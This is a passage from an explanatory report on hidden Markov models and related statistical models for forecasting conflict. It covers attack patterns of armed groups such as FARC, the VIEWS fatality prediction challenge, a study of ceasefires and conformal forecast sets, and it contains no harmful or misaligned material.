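where *r* is the true frequency of each kind of event and *n* is noise, including unrelated events and false rumours. *D* contains the share of each kind that journalists report, and *M* contains the chances that the program gives an event the right code or a wrong one. The HMM sees only *x*. If *D* or *M* changes and stays changed, the easiest way for the model to fit the data is to switch to another hidden state.

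Suppose there is fighting on 40% of days throughout a conflict. A news agency reports the fighting on half of those days, then opens a local office and reports it on 90% of them. The share of days with a report of fighting rises from 20% to 36%, and an HMM would represent this as a lasting change from a calmer state to a more violent one. The opposite can happen as a war goes on, because journalists report the start of a war more fully than the fighting that follows.

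Changes in the software can have the same effect. In Schrodt's Middle East data, a new version of the coding, which skipped complicated sentences, generally produced smaller monthly conflict scores than the old version. An analyst who joined the two versions could mistake the change for an easing of tensions.

Coverage matters so much because most of the information is in the number of reports. Schrodt and Gerner tried to sort months in the Middle East into known phases of conflict. They classified 85.6% correctly using a detailed scale that gives each kind of event its own weight. Counting all events equally raised this to 94.4%, and recording only whether there had been any report still gave 89.2%. Editors may send reporters where they expect trouble, so the amount of coverage can be a useful predictor. But a model that relies on it will fail when an agency closes an office or a bigger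 story breaks elsewhere.

Correcting for coverage is difficult. Qiao and colleagues divided each day's protest mentions by the average for the previous 90 days. This removes the effect of GDELT's long-term growth, but it also makes any protest movement that lasts longer than three months look normal.

Schrodt and Gerner suggest comparing two sources to estimate the total number of events, as biologists estimate a fish population from two catches. If one newspaper reports 60 clashes, another reports 50 and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The calculation assumes that the newspapers choose their stories independently. In practice both are likely to report the biggest clashes, so the true total is probably higher.

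A safer test would measure outcomes with a different kind of source, such as deaths recorded by hospitals or human-rights groups. If a new news office produced more reports and the model mistook them for an escalation, the test would show the error because deaths would not have risen with the reports.

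## Attacks by armed groups

An attack has a date, a place and often a known perpetrator, so databases of attacks are less ambiguous than coded news reports of threats and accusations. *Hidden Markov models for the activity profile of terrorist groups* (Raghavan, Galstyan and Tartakovsky, 2013) uses such databases to model how often a single group attacks. Its main example is FARC, a Marxist guerrilla group in Colombia. The RAND Corporation's database lists 604 FARC attacks from 1998 to 2006, more than a third of them in 2002.

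### The Active and Inactive states

In their model, the group is either Active or Inactive and can switch only at the end of a fixed window, such as 15 days. The number of attacks on a day, *M*, follows a "hurdle-based geometric" distribution. In this report's notation, for state *i*,

Pr(*M* = 0) = 1 − π<sub>*i*</sub>

Pr(*M* = *k*) = π<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − ρ<sub>*i*</sub>) ρ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*k*−1</sup> for *k* = 1, 2, …

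The hurdle is getting started. The group attacks at all on a given day with probability π, and after each attack it adds another on the same day with probability ρ. With 15-day windows, Baum–Welch gave these estimates for FARC:

| State | Chance of any attack in a day (π) | Chance of another the same day (ρ) | Average attacks in 15 days | Share of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0.096 | 0.076 | 1.6 | 81% |
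| Active | 0.402 | 0.310 | 8.7 | 19% |

Raghavan and colleagues compared six distributions for the daily counts. Five fitted the Inactive days about equally well. The hurdle distribution had the best AIC on the Active days, where a Poisson distribution predicted too few days without attacks.

Knowing the state would help a forecaster only moderately. FARC attacked on 39% of the days labelled Active and 9% of the other days, so knowing these labels perfectly would improve the Brier score of single-day forecasts by about 11% over always forecasting the base rate.

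The FARC estimates barely changed as the window length varied from one to 30 days. The estimates for Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, were much less stable, with the share of time in the Active state ranging from 8% to 26% depending on window length. With 20-day windows, the estimates imply six attacks in an average Active window. The Viterbi algorithm labelled 69 windows Active, which would require about 414 attacks, but the record for 1981–1996 has only 163. Baum–Welch had probably fitted the Active state to one or two exceptional windows.

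That record was also very incomplete. Another source, the Global Terrorism Database, lists at least 4,000 Shining Path attacks for the same years, as Raghavan, Galstyan and Tartakovsky (2012) note in a preprint with the same title. They tested the effect of gaps in the FARC data by adding attacks from that database. Adding 5% more attacks changed almost no labels, and adding 65% more changed the label on about 10% of days.

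### A common cause or a chain reaction

In an HMM, attacks cluster because they share a cause. The group has changed its tactics, say, or gained recruits, and attacks more often until that changes again. Porter and White (2012), in *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity*, explain clustering by contagion, using a daily version of the Hawkes models that seismologists apply to aftershocks. In their model, the chance of at least one attack on day *t* is

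1 − exp( −*B* − α Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *g*(*t* − *t<sub>i</sub>*) )

*B* is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all past attack days *t<sub>i</sub>*. The function *g* spreads the effect of each attack day over the days that follow, and α is roughly the number of further attack days that each attack day directly produces.

Porter and White fitted the model to attacks by all groups in Indonesia and Timor-Leste from 1994 to 2000 and estimated α at 0.89. They estimated that the chance of an attack is 1.2% a day after a long quiet period, rises to 12.6% the day after a single attack, and falls back to 2.7% by the eleventh day.

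In an HMM, an attack changes only the forecaster's estimate of the state. Raghavan and colleagues don't publish FARC's transition matrix, so suppose Active spells last 60 days on average and Inactive spells last 250 days, which matches the 19% share in the table. After a long quiet period, one attack raises the probability that FARC is Active from 1.1% to 3.5%. The probability of an attack the next day is then 10.7%, compared with 9.9% without the first attack.

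As with company rescues, the difference matters for prevention. If α is 0.89 and police prevent one day of attacks, they also prevent an average of about eight further attack days that would have followed from it. In the HMM they prevent only that day's attacks, because the group is still Active. To prevent later attacks, they would have to change the group's state, for example by cutting off its money.

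Raghavan and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring clustering within each state. FARC's attacks cluster strongly over the whole record but not within the Active or Inactive periods, as the HMM implies. But the algorithm chose those periods by how many attacks they contained. Sorting any clustered record into busy and quiet windows removes much of the clustering, even when contagion caused it, so this test can't distinguish their explanation from contagion.

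*Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data* (Mohler, 2013) combines both mechanisms in one model. The expected number of attacks in a week is the sum of a background rate, which drifts at random, and a contribution from past attacks. The drifting rate is a continuous hidden factor, like frailty in the default models. Mohler first tested the method on simulated data with no contagion. It still attributed up to a sixth of events in busy periods to contagion, so a small estimate of contagion in real data may not reflect real contagion. Mohler then applied the model to attacks in Northern Ireland and Israel, civilian deaths in Fallujah and crime in Chicago. Both mechanisms mattered for the Chicago crimes, while the level of contagion varied more widely among the conflicts.

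### Predicting the next attack

Raghavan and colleagues compared their HMM with Porter and White's self-exciting model on the FARC data and an updated version of the Indonesian data, using the waits between attack days as observations. The self-exciting model had the better AIC for Indonesia, by 22 to 27 points once there were at least 165 waits. The HMM did better for FARC, but by at most seven points. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that a hidden state suits a single organisation better than a region where many groups operate. This is plausible, but they tested only one example of each.

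They also fitted both models to the first part of each record and predicted later waits. If the forecast is *f* days and the actual wait is *T*, the error is |*T* − *f*| / (*T* + *f*), so lower is better:

| Waits used for fitting | FARC, self-exciting | FARC, HMM | Indonesia, self-exciting | Indonesia, HMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.3% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 43.3% |
| 150 | 43.0% | 35.8% | 42.8% | 38.8% |
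| 200 | 40.4% | 35.6% | 43.5% | 34.0% |

The HMM also beat a simple reference forecast, the average of past waits, when there was enough data to fit the model.

The comparison with the self-exciting model is unfair, though. To predict a wait, Raghavan and colleagues divided 1 by that model's chance of an attack on a single day, which assumes the chance stays the same until the next attack. In a self-exciting model, it falls with every quiet day. After an isolated attack in Indonesia, their formula gives a wait of about 8 days, while Porter and White's own formula, which allows for the decline, gives about 44. The error measure also favors forecasts that are too short. If waits follow an exponential distribution, forecasting about four-fifths of the true average gets the best score.

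Porter and White ran a better test of their own model. They forecast every day from 2001 to 2007, updating the parameters daily, and summed the log of the probability given to each outcome. The self-exciting model scored 27.0 points higher than a constant rate, a modest gain equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 1% more probability each day. A model with a smooth trend, a yearly cycle and no contagion scored 21.6 points higher than the constant rate. Most of the improvement therefore came from following slow changes in the level of violence, which an HMM might also do.

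The other competing model is a threshold model by the economists Enders and Sandler, which switches between two equations that predict the number of attacks from past numbers. The switches correspond to major political events, so the regimes are visible, as in an observed Markov model. Raghavan and colleagues don't compare it with the HMM numerically, but they point out that it describes terrorism worldwide rather than the behaviour of one group.

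All these models have trouble when a group changes permanently. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2025), which forecasts attack counts with a neural network, notes that wars, regime changes and new organisations can fundamentally change the pattern of attacks. The waits between FARC's attacks shortened in early 1998, lengthened until March 2000 and shortened again until August 2004. Raghavan and colleagues link the lengthening to American funding for the fight against FARC. A model with two fixed attack rates can only approximate such gradual changes by switching between those rates.

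### How long a change takes to show

Raghavan and colleagues ran the Viterbi algorithm on the complete record, so later attacks helped date each switch, although they present their method as a way to identify sudden changes quickly. In *Tracking Changes in Resilience and Level of Coordination in Terrorist Groups*, Raghavan and Tartakovsky (2016) acknowledge that the approach is retrospective. They add that attacks are so rare that a group may have changed again by the time an analyst has enough data to fit the model.

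An analyst working in real time would have to use the filter. With the FARC estimates, each day's record multiplies the odds that the group is Active:

| Attacks that day | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| One | 3.1 |
| Two | 12.8 |
| Three | 52 |

Suppose the state can change on any day and spells have the average lengths assumed earlier. Suppose also that, after a long quiet period, FARC becomes Active and attacks once every other day. The filtered probability of the Active state first exceeds 50% on day 11, at the sixth attack. If there are three attacks on the first day, the probability passes 50% on day 3. A change is therefore much easier to recognise when it begins with coordinated attacks than when it begins with single ones.

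A filter this responsive also sometimes wrongly indicates that a group is no longer Active. Six days without an attack reduce the probability that the group is Active from 95% to 45%, but a group that is still Active would have such a gap about once every 54 days. Fixing the state for 15 days at a time reduces this switching between states, but an analyst who waits until the end of each window to label it learns of changes later.

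The 2012 preprint also tested an alarm that doesn't need a hidden state. It tracks a moving average,

*R<sub>n</sub>* = (1 − λ) *R*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + λ*Z<sub>n</sub>*

where *Z<sub>n</sub>* is the number of attacks in window *n*, and signals a change when *R<sub>n</sub>* crosses a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. With the preferred weight of λ = 0.1 and 15-day windows, the average takes seven windows, or 105 days, to move halfway to a new level. The alarm caught the major increases in FARC's activity and missed the minor ones, which the HMM labelled with the help of hindsight.

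Raghavan and Tartakovsky found that their HMM methods could keep either false alarms or missed changes low, but not both. They propose comparing how attacks are spread across the days in successive time windows, without fitting a model first. They report that this approach made few errors of either kind on simulated data and the FARC record.

### Syria and Iraq

Galstyan also worked on the study of military actions in the Middle East and North Africa mentioned in the previous section. In that study, Hossain and colleagues at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute tested their models on two armed actors (ISIS and the Syrian army), two countries (Syria and Iraq) and two cities (Aleppo and Mosul). They report that the HMM's predictions were effective at different lead times. The six tests are not fully independent, because the same battle can count towards an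 actor, a country and a city.

They also report that real-time data from outside sources improved methods that otherwise used only past events. Alongside the HMM, they used regularized autoregressive models, which predict from past values and penalize large coefficients to limit overfitting. Even if the outside data improved an autoregressive model, it might not improve an HMM, because the HMM's filtered state may already contain some of that information.

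### Work from 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer out-of-sample test of an HMM on attacks by armed groups. Recent work has mostly developed the self-exciting models. *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) applies one to attacks in Afghanistan and Pakistan from 2018 to 2021. *Multivariate Spatio-Temporal Neural Hawkes Processes* (2026) studies four groups in Pakistan and criticises an earlier model in which the effect of one attack on others is fixed as either triggering or inhibiting. The paper uses a neural network to let this effect vary, because a group might retaliate after a rival's attack in one year and hold back in another.

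The closest recent forecasting test covers whole countries and uses models without hidden states. In *Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity*, Ahn and Lee (2026) fitted ARIMA models, which predict from past values and past errors, to weekly counts of conflict events in the Middle East from 2017 to 2024. They forecast the first half of 2025 for 14 countries without updating the forecasts as new data arrived. In several countries the forecasts stayed near the right level but missed abrupt changes. In Lebanon the average error was 243 events a week. These results slightly overstate the accuracy of the forecasts because Ahn and Lee weighted the models by their errors in 2025, the test period, as they acknowledge.

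They also found that changes in conflict activity stay positively correlated for only about two to six days. Hidden states could still last for months. When a group switches from Inactive to Active, the change may be over in a day, while the higher level of violence continues until the group switches back.

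## War and peace by country and month

Randahl and Vegelius tried both an HMM and an observed Markov model, whose states the researcher defines, in a competition to forecast changes in the number of people killed in African conflicts. They report in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (2024) that the observed Markov model outperformed the HMM. They had described that work in a 2022 article.

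VIEWS, a public early-warning system that the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University run together, organised the competition. Beating the HMM in it was not necessarily a sign of skill. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. The competition also measured deaths as log(deaths + 1). On this scale a rise from 0 to 10 deaths counts for slightly more than a rise from 100 to 1,000, so small outbreaks had a large influence on the results.

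### States from two months of deaths

Randahl and Vegelius define four states by whether anyone died in the previous month and in the present one. The data on deaths come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and cover only conflicts in which at least one side is a government.

| State | Deaths last month | Deaths this month | Possible states next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | No | No | Peace, escalation |
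| Escalation | No | Yes | War, de-escalation |
| War | Yes | Yes | War, de-escalation |
| De-escalation | Yes | No | Peace, escalation |

Only one death in each of two successive months is needed for the label "war". Without other inputs, the model would be a Markov chain on the last two observations, the same kind of model that tied with the HMM on the Old Faithful eruptions.

Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, estimated the transition matrix separately for 86 countries with some history of conflict and averaged the results. The average matrix implies these chances of at least one death in a later month:

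| State now | Next month | Three months ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 11% | 19% | 25% |
| De-escalation | 35% | 28% | 28% |
| Escalation | 50% | 43% | 34% |
| War | 72% | 51% | 37% |

A chain that used only the latest month would forecast a 64% chance of deaths in the next month if the latest had deaths, and 14% if it did not. For forecasts one month ahead, adding the month before slightly raises the greatest possible improvement in the Brier score over the base rate, from 25% to 29%. Six months ahead, the forecasts are close to 28%, the long-run share of months with deaths.

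### Simulated paths

Randahl and Vegelius add other information about each country to forecast further ahead and to predict how many people will die. They condense data on politics, past violence, economic development, military spending, population, the environment and conflict in neighbouring countries into eleven variables. A twelfth variable adds up the country's past deaths, with the weight of each death halving every 12 months, so the full model has a much longer memory than its four states alone would give it.

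A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the chance of each possible move between states. A second kind, a quantile regression forest, estimates the whole distribution of deaths in a month of escalation or war. The forecast then comes from simulation:

1. Start from the country's latest known state and use the first forest to get the probabilities of the two possible next states.
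2. Draw one of them at random.
3. If it is escalation or war, draw a number of deaths from the second forest. Otherwise the number is zero.
4. Repeat from the new state until the end of the forecast period.

Many such paths give a distribution of deaths for each future month. A path can stay at zero deaths for most of the year and then enter a war, so the forecast can include a small chance of many deaths even when peace is most likely.

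Randahl and Vegelius agree that the real states of a conflict are not observable, and treat their four states as a useful approximation. They argue that fixing the states in advance leaves less to estimate than in an HMM, and lets the researcher model deaths with any method instead of assuming a particular distribution in each state.

The drawback is that states are assigned directly from the records, with no allowance for errors. Under the average matrix above, one wrongly reported death in a peaceful country would raise the forecast chance of deaths the following month from 11% to 50%. An HMM could give the report little weight and keep most of the probability on its peaceful state. The four states also put a country with one death a month in the same category as Ukraine, so the forests have to use the other variables to distinguish them.

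### The VIEWS challenge and its scores

Teams in the second VIEWS competition forecast the number of deaths itself, as a probability distribution. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, July 2024) describes the rules and the models. Thirteen teams had until 23 June 2024 to submit prospective forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They used data up to April 2024, so the forecasts were three to fourteen months ahead. Teams could forecast for countries, for small grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, or for both, and they submitted up to 1,000 random draws for each place and month.

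The main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast in which *F*(*x*) is the chance of *x* deaths or fewer, and an actual number *y*,

CRPS = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> [ *F*(*x*) − 1(*y* ≤ *x*) ]<sup>2</sup>

where 1(*y* ≤ *x*) is 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over *x* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each term is the Brier score for the question "will there be *x* deaths or fewer?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is just the size of the error. Lower is better.

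Hegre and colleagues compare two example forecasts, one that gives a 90% probability to no deaths and 10% to 101 deaths, and another that gives 50% to no deaths and 50% to 120. If nobody dies, the first scores 1.01 and the second 30. If 101 people die, the first scores 81.81 and the second again scores 30. The first scores worse in that case, even though it included the exact number of deaths, because it gave that number too little probability.

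The organisers also used two secondary scores:

- For the log score, deaths fall into eleven ranges, from exactly zero to more than 1,000. The organisers add one imaginary draw to each range, so that no outcome has a probability of zero, and the score can then go from 0.014 to about 10.
- The interval score takes the range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. It is the width of that range, plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A range of 0 to 100 scores 100 if 80 people die and 1,100 if 150 die.

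### Results for 2018–2023

One year contains few new wars, so teams also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the year before. Randahl and Vegelius entered their observed Markov model and a version with hidden states. These are some of the average scores for countries:

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder | 44.9 | 0.68 | 807 |
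| Observed Markov model | 45.9 | 0.58 | 868 |
| ConflictForecast | 47.5 | 0.62 | 770 |
| Last 12 months (Conflictology) | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |
| Hidden-state version | 49.5 | 0.70 | 847 |
| Always zero | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |

ShapeFinder finds past sequences of deaths that resemble the recent one and averages what came next. ConflictForecast applies a random forest to past violence and topics in the news. Conflictology is a reference forecast from the VIEWS team that treats a country's last 12 monthly totals as 12 equally likely outcomes.

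The observed Markov model had the best log score of any entry and improved on Conflictology's CRPS by 7%. The hidden-state version did no better than Conflictology on the CRPS and worse on the log score, although it had a better interval score than the observed model. On average, the observed model assigned about 9% more probability than the hidden-state version to the range that occurred. This counts against hidden states here, but the two entries differ in more than whether the states are hidden. Hegre and colleagues call the hidden-state version a hidden "pseudo-Markov" model that also relaxes the usual assumptions about the transition matrix.

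A few wars also have a very large effect on the CRPS. The score for "always zero" equals the average number of deaths per country and month, which was 23 in 2019 and 121 in 2022. The years 2021 and 2022 account for two-thirds of Conflictology's total CRPS over the six years. In 2022, when the war in Ukraine escalated, Conflictology did slightly worse than "always zero", scoring 124 against 121.

The same is true of later years. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025, more than three times as many as in any other country. Missing Ukraine's total by 10% every month that year would add about 2.5 to a CRPS averaged over 191 countries, compared with the observed Markov model's lead of 3.5 over Conflictology.

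Repeating the latest figure is risky for the same reason. Another reference forecast was centred on the last known monthly total, from October 2022, for every month of 2023. It scored 679 for that year, when the average number of deaths was only 54, so the errors must come from forecasts that were far too high.

These tests are out-of-sample but not prospective. Teams presented preliminary forecasts for 2018–2021 at a workshop in October 2023 and could then revise their models before the final deadline.

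### The forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025

In the prospective ranking, however, Conflictology ranked first for both countries and grid cells as of February 2025, according to PRIO, the Oslo institute. The observed Markov model was close behind for countries, as was Patrick Brandt's regression model, which assumes a negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for highly variable counts. PRIO did not name any hidden-state model among the leaders.

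Brandt's model is a reason to be cautious about both rankings. Its CRPS for 2018–2023 was 132, more than twice the score for always forecasting zero, but it ranked near the top a few months into the real test. A model that is badly wrong about one or two wars can still score very well in a year without a similar surprise.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes Conflictology, a simple method whose forecast for every month of 2018 uses the monthly deaths from November 2016 to October 2017. If people died in three of those 12 months, the forecast chance of deaths is 25% for each month of 2018. If nobody died, the chance is zero, so the method cannot predict a new war. It probably scores well because most countries stay peaceful and large wars often continue at a similar level.

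The organisers added Conflictology after the challenge had begun, so it isn't an official benchmark. Two participants, Drauz and Becker, had already submitted the same basic idea, but they tuned the length of the history for each country and forecast horizon. Their CRPS for 2018–2023 was 54.5, so the tuning seems to have made the forecasts worse overall.

As of December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published the complete evaluation that Hegre and colleagues planned for autumn 2025. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a project report, says that the challenge ended with a closing event in 2025 and refers to an online leaderboard for the scores. The February 2025 standings cover only part of the forecast year and rely on UCDP's preliminary death counts, while the 2018–2023 scores use final ones.

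On this evidence, the observed Markov model performs about as well as the best simple forecast, but nobody has shown in a prospective test that it is better. The evidence for the hidden-state version is even weaker.

### Hidden states and ceasefires

Hidden states may still be useful for explaining conflicts. Williams and colleagues use them to study whether ceasefires reduce violence. The obvious method, comparing deaths before and after, gives results that depend on how many weeks are compared. With four weeks on each side, they find that deaths fall by an average of 2.4 a week (95% interval 1.1 to 3.8), but some other choices show no significant change. Longer periods also include more weeks of peace, because most conflicts eventually end anyway.

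Their HMM estimates when each country is in conflict instead of using the same period for all of them. It covers weekly battle deaths in 170 countries from 1989 to 2018 and has three states: non-violent, stable violence and intensified violence. The researchers label a week as non-violent if it is at least 60 days from any death and belongs to a period of at least two years without one. The model infers the states of all other weeks. In state *i*, the expected number of deaths is

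*a<sub>i</sub>*/*c* + (ρ<sub>*i*</sub>/*c*) × (average weekly deaths over the last four weeks)

Here *a<sub>i</sub>*/*c* is a baseline and ρ<sub>*i*</sub>/*c* is the strength of escalation, which is zero in the non-violent state. As in Hamilton's model of economic growth, an observation can depend on earlier observations as well as on the state. After four weeks with none, the expected number of deaths in the next week is 0.02 in the non-violent state, 3.7 in stable violence and 239 in intensified violence.

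These averages include many weeks without deaths. The estimates imply that a country in stable violence that has had no deaths for four weeks still has a 71% chance of no deaths in the fifth. Under Randahl and Vegelius's rules, applied to weeks, this would count as peace. That is a good reason for a researcher to use a hidden state when trying to tell whether a conflict has ended or only paused.

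The transition probabilities depend on ceasefires as well as on population, income and democracy. With the other variables at their averages, the estimates give these weekly chances for a country in stable violence:

| Change | No ceasefire | Two weeks before a ceasefire | First five weeks of a ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence stops | 0.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Violence intensifies | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

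Over the five weeks, violence has about a 14% chance of stopping with a ceasefire, compared with 4% without one. Most ceasefires therefore do not end the violence within that time, even if they cause the whole difference. Williams and colleagues regard the rise in violence before ceasefires as a major finding. The two sides may fight harder to improve their positions before a truce, or heavier fighting may make a truce more attractive.

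Neither result establishes cause and effect. In the same model, a non-violent country is about 18 times as likely to enter stable violence during a ceasefire period, mostly because ceasefires happen where there is a conflict. Governments and rebels may also agree to a ceasefire when they already expect the fighting to ease. The model doesn't entirely avoid the problem of choosing a period, since the researchers set the two weeks before and the five weeks after.

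The researchers also find a greater chance of intensified violence before a ceasefire when they use UCDP's low or high estimates of deaths. But the effect on the number of deaths within the intensified-violence state changes sign, from strongly positive with the low estimates to negative with the high ones.

The model would need more work before it could forecast. For countries with large populations, the escalation term can exceed 1, so simulated deaths grow without limit. The researchers left India out of their simulation study because its simulations exceeded their cap on weekly deaths so often. They also kept three countries out of the fitting and charted their inferred states, but didn't score forecasts of deaths against a simple reference.

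### Sets of possible futures

A forecaster can also give a set of possible sequences, such as "peace, peace, escalation", that should contain the true one 80% of the time. The direct method lists the most probable sequences under the fitted chain until their probabilities add up to 80%. This works only if the fitted chain is accurate. Basarkar, Randahl, Williams and colleagues instead tried conformal prediction, which tests each possible future against the country's own history. They used a version that Nettasinghe and colleagues developed for HMMs in 2023, but applied it to the four observed states.

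The method relies on a property of Markov chains. If the transition matrix is constant, two sequences are equally probable when they begin in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of move. For each possible future, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Add the proposed future to the end of the real history and estimate the transition matrix from the combined sequence.
2. Take the state at the very end and cut the sequence each time that state occurs.
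3. Shuffle the blocks between the cuts, which leaves the number of each kind of move unchanged.
4. For the real order and every shuffled one, measure how unusual the last few months look under the estimated matrix.
5. For an 80% set, keep the proposed future unless it is among the most unusual 20%.

For example, if P, E, W and D stand for the four states, the combined sequence might be P E W D P P E D P. It ends in P, so the blocks are P E W D, P and P E D, followed by the final P. Putting the second block first gives P P E W D P E D P, which has the same moves in a different order. If the proposed future is typical of the country, it should not stand out from such rearrangements.

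Basarkar and colleagues tested the method on the 86 countries, with data up to December 2024 and forecasts for the next one to six months. The share of sets that contained the true sequence was close to the target at every length. The direct method's sets contained it too often when the target was low. For example, a 50% set for next month in a country at peace has to include "peace", which alone may have a 90% chance.

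Good coverage does not make the sets informative. There are only 64 possible sequences over six months, because each state has two possible successors. In simulations based on the average matrix, these were the average numbers of sequences in a six-month set:

| Target coverage | Conformal | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 25 | 10 |
| 95% | 50 | 34 |

A set that contains 50 of the 64 possible futures rules out very little. At the other extreme, the one-month conformal sets with a target of 55% contained an average of 0.86 sequences, so at least 14% of them were empty. Empty sets help keep the coverage at the target but are useless as forecasts.

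Basarkar and colleagues see a larger advantage for the conformal sets in longer forecasts. For Ethiopia and the Central African Republic, most sequences in the direct sets end in peace after a year, while most in the conformal sets end in conflict. They interpret the conformal result as a high chance of conflict, but the share of sequences that end in conflict is not a probability. If a set contained all 64 possible six-month sequences, exactly half would end in a month with deaths, even for a peaceful country.

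The coverage guarantee also requires the transition matrix to stay the same over time, although the estimate of the matrix need not be accurate. If a country becomes more prone to war, its old and new months are no longer interchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Countries with constant histories

The method does not give useful conformal sets for countries that have hardly ever changed state. Sweden was at peace in all 420 months of the history that Basarkar and colleagues used, but its set for the next six months is full of sequences with escalation and war. The only sequence that ends in peace is the one in which Sweden stays at peace for all six months.

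This happens because the method cuts the history at each earlier month in the same state as the last month of the proposed future. If that future ends in peace, every peaceful month is a separate block, and any disturbance stands out against hundreds of rearrangements. If it ends in war, there is no earlier war at which to cut, so all 420 months form one block that cannot move. With no rearrangements to compare, the method accepts most of these futures. The coverage guarantee still holds, but Sweden's long record of peace has almost no influence on the result, and six months of peace would give a similar set of accepted futures.

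The direct method has the opposite problem. It estimates the probability of leaving peace as zero, so its set contains only the sequence of unbroken peace, whether the history covers six months or 420.

This case is common. Basarkar and colleagues excluded 105 of the 191 countries from their main test because they had almost no variation, so the good coverage applies to fewer than half of all countries. Many of the excluded countries are places where an early warning would be most valuable, because nobody expects a war there. The researchers tried adding an imaginary month of peace after the forecast period, which reduced Sweden's set to the single peaceful sequence. But this assumes that the country returns to peace, and the guarantee no longer applies.

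They compare the problem with Laplace's question about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace's rule gives a probability of (*T* + 1)/(*T* + 2) that something which has happened *T* times in a row will happen again. After 420 peaceful months, it implies a 1.4% chance that Sweden's peace breaks within six months. Learning from many countries at once can also produce a small but positive probability. In the ceasefire HMM, which does this, a non-violent country with average characteristics has about a 1.6% chance of entering stable violence within six months.

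## Whether simpler models or neural networks forecast as well

Forecasting doesn't require knowing what state the process is in. A forecaster can instead look up what usually followed the same recent observations in the past. A higher-order Markov chain does this, as an observed Markov model whose state is the last few observations. In the quiet/active example, after an event and then a blank, the HMM forecasts 0.216. A chain on the last observation forecasts 0.112, but a chain on the last two also forecasts 0.216. Whether such a chain is practical depends on how many past observations it needs and how much data that requires.

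### How much memory a forecast needs

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that a short window is enough on average. They compare two forecasters. One knows the HMM exactly and has seen the whole past. The other knows only how often each outcome follows each pattern of ℓ observations. If the HMM has *m* hidden states, the second forecaster's log score is worse by an average of at most

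log *m* / ℓ

A window of log *m* / ε steps, where *m* is the number of states, is therefore enough to keep the average loss below ε. This window doubles if the permitted loss is halved, but grows by only log 2 / ε steps if the number of states doubles.

The formula does not include how long the states last. Sharan and colleagues give the extreme case of an HMM that repeats one fixed string of zeros and ones forever, so its starting point always matters. If the string is random and 1,000 digits long, about 15 consecutive digits are usually enough to find the current position and predict every later digit.

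The proof rests on a limit to how much the distant past can reveal:

1. In an HMM, everything the past says about the future passes through the present hidden state. One of *m* states can carry at most log *m* of information, measured in the same units as the log score.
2. Suppose a newcomer knows the model but starts watching only today. Over the coming steps, their total loss compared with someone who saw the whole past equals the information they missed, so it never exceeds log *m*, however long they watch.
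3. During the first ℓ steps, a forecaster with a full window of ℓ observations always has at least as much information as the newcomer. Their total loss over those steps is also at most log *m*, and dividing by ℓ gives the average.

The newcomer's forecasts can't stay badly wrong for long. When one differs greatly from the expert's, the newcomer tends to learn a lot about the hidden state from the outcome, and the next forecast improves.

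For a small model, the guarantee is too loose to help choose a window. In the quiet/active example, always forecasting the base rate gives a log score only about 0.026 per step worse than the HMM's filter. The formula guarantees a smaller gap only for windows of 27 steps or more, which have at least 134 million possible patterns, yet a three-step window comes within about 0.001 of the filter. The formula has to hold for every HMM with *m* states, and Sharan and colleagues show that some of them need windows of about the length it gives.

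The theorem also limits only the average error, so a chain could forecast badly at the start of every war and still satisfy it, because wars seldom start. Sharan and colleagues think average error is a poor measure for language, where meaning depends on rare long-range connections, but a sensible one for financial forecasting.

### What the patterns cost

A binary window of ℓ steps has 2<sup>ℓ</sup> patterns, and the forecaster must estimate a probability for each. A rare pattern adds about as much to the average error as a common one, because the forecaster has fewer past cases to estimate its probability from but also uses that estimate less often. For the quiet/active example, the table shows the reduction in Brier score compared with always forecasting the base rate, using a standard approximation for this estimation error.

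| Observations used | Probabilities to estimate | Exact probabilities | Estimated from 1,000 steps | Estimated from 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 2 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Last two | 4 | 5.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Last three | 8 | 5.8% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Last four | 16 | 6.0% | 3.5% | below 0 |

With exact parameters, the HMM's filter achieves about 6.1%. It has four parameters, so estimating them should lower this figure by roughly as much as it does for the chain on the last two observations. The HMM would then achieve about 5.5% after 1,000 steps and 3.7% after 240. It beats the best chain in both cases, but by less than one percentage point, and only because the data came from an HMM.

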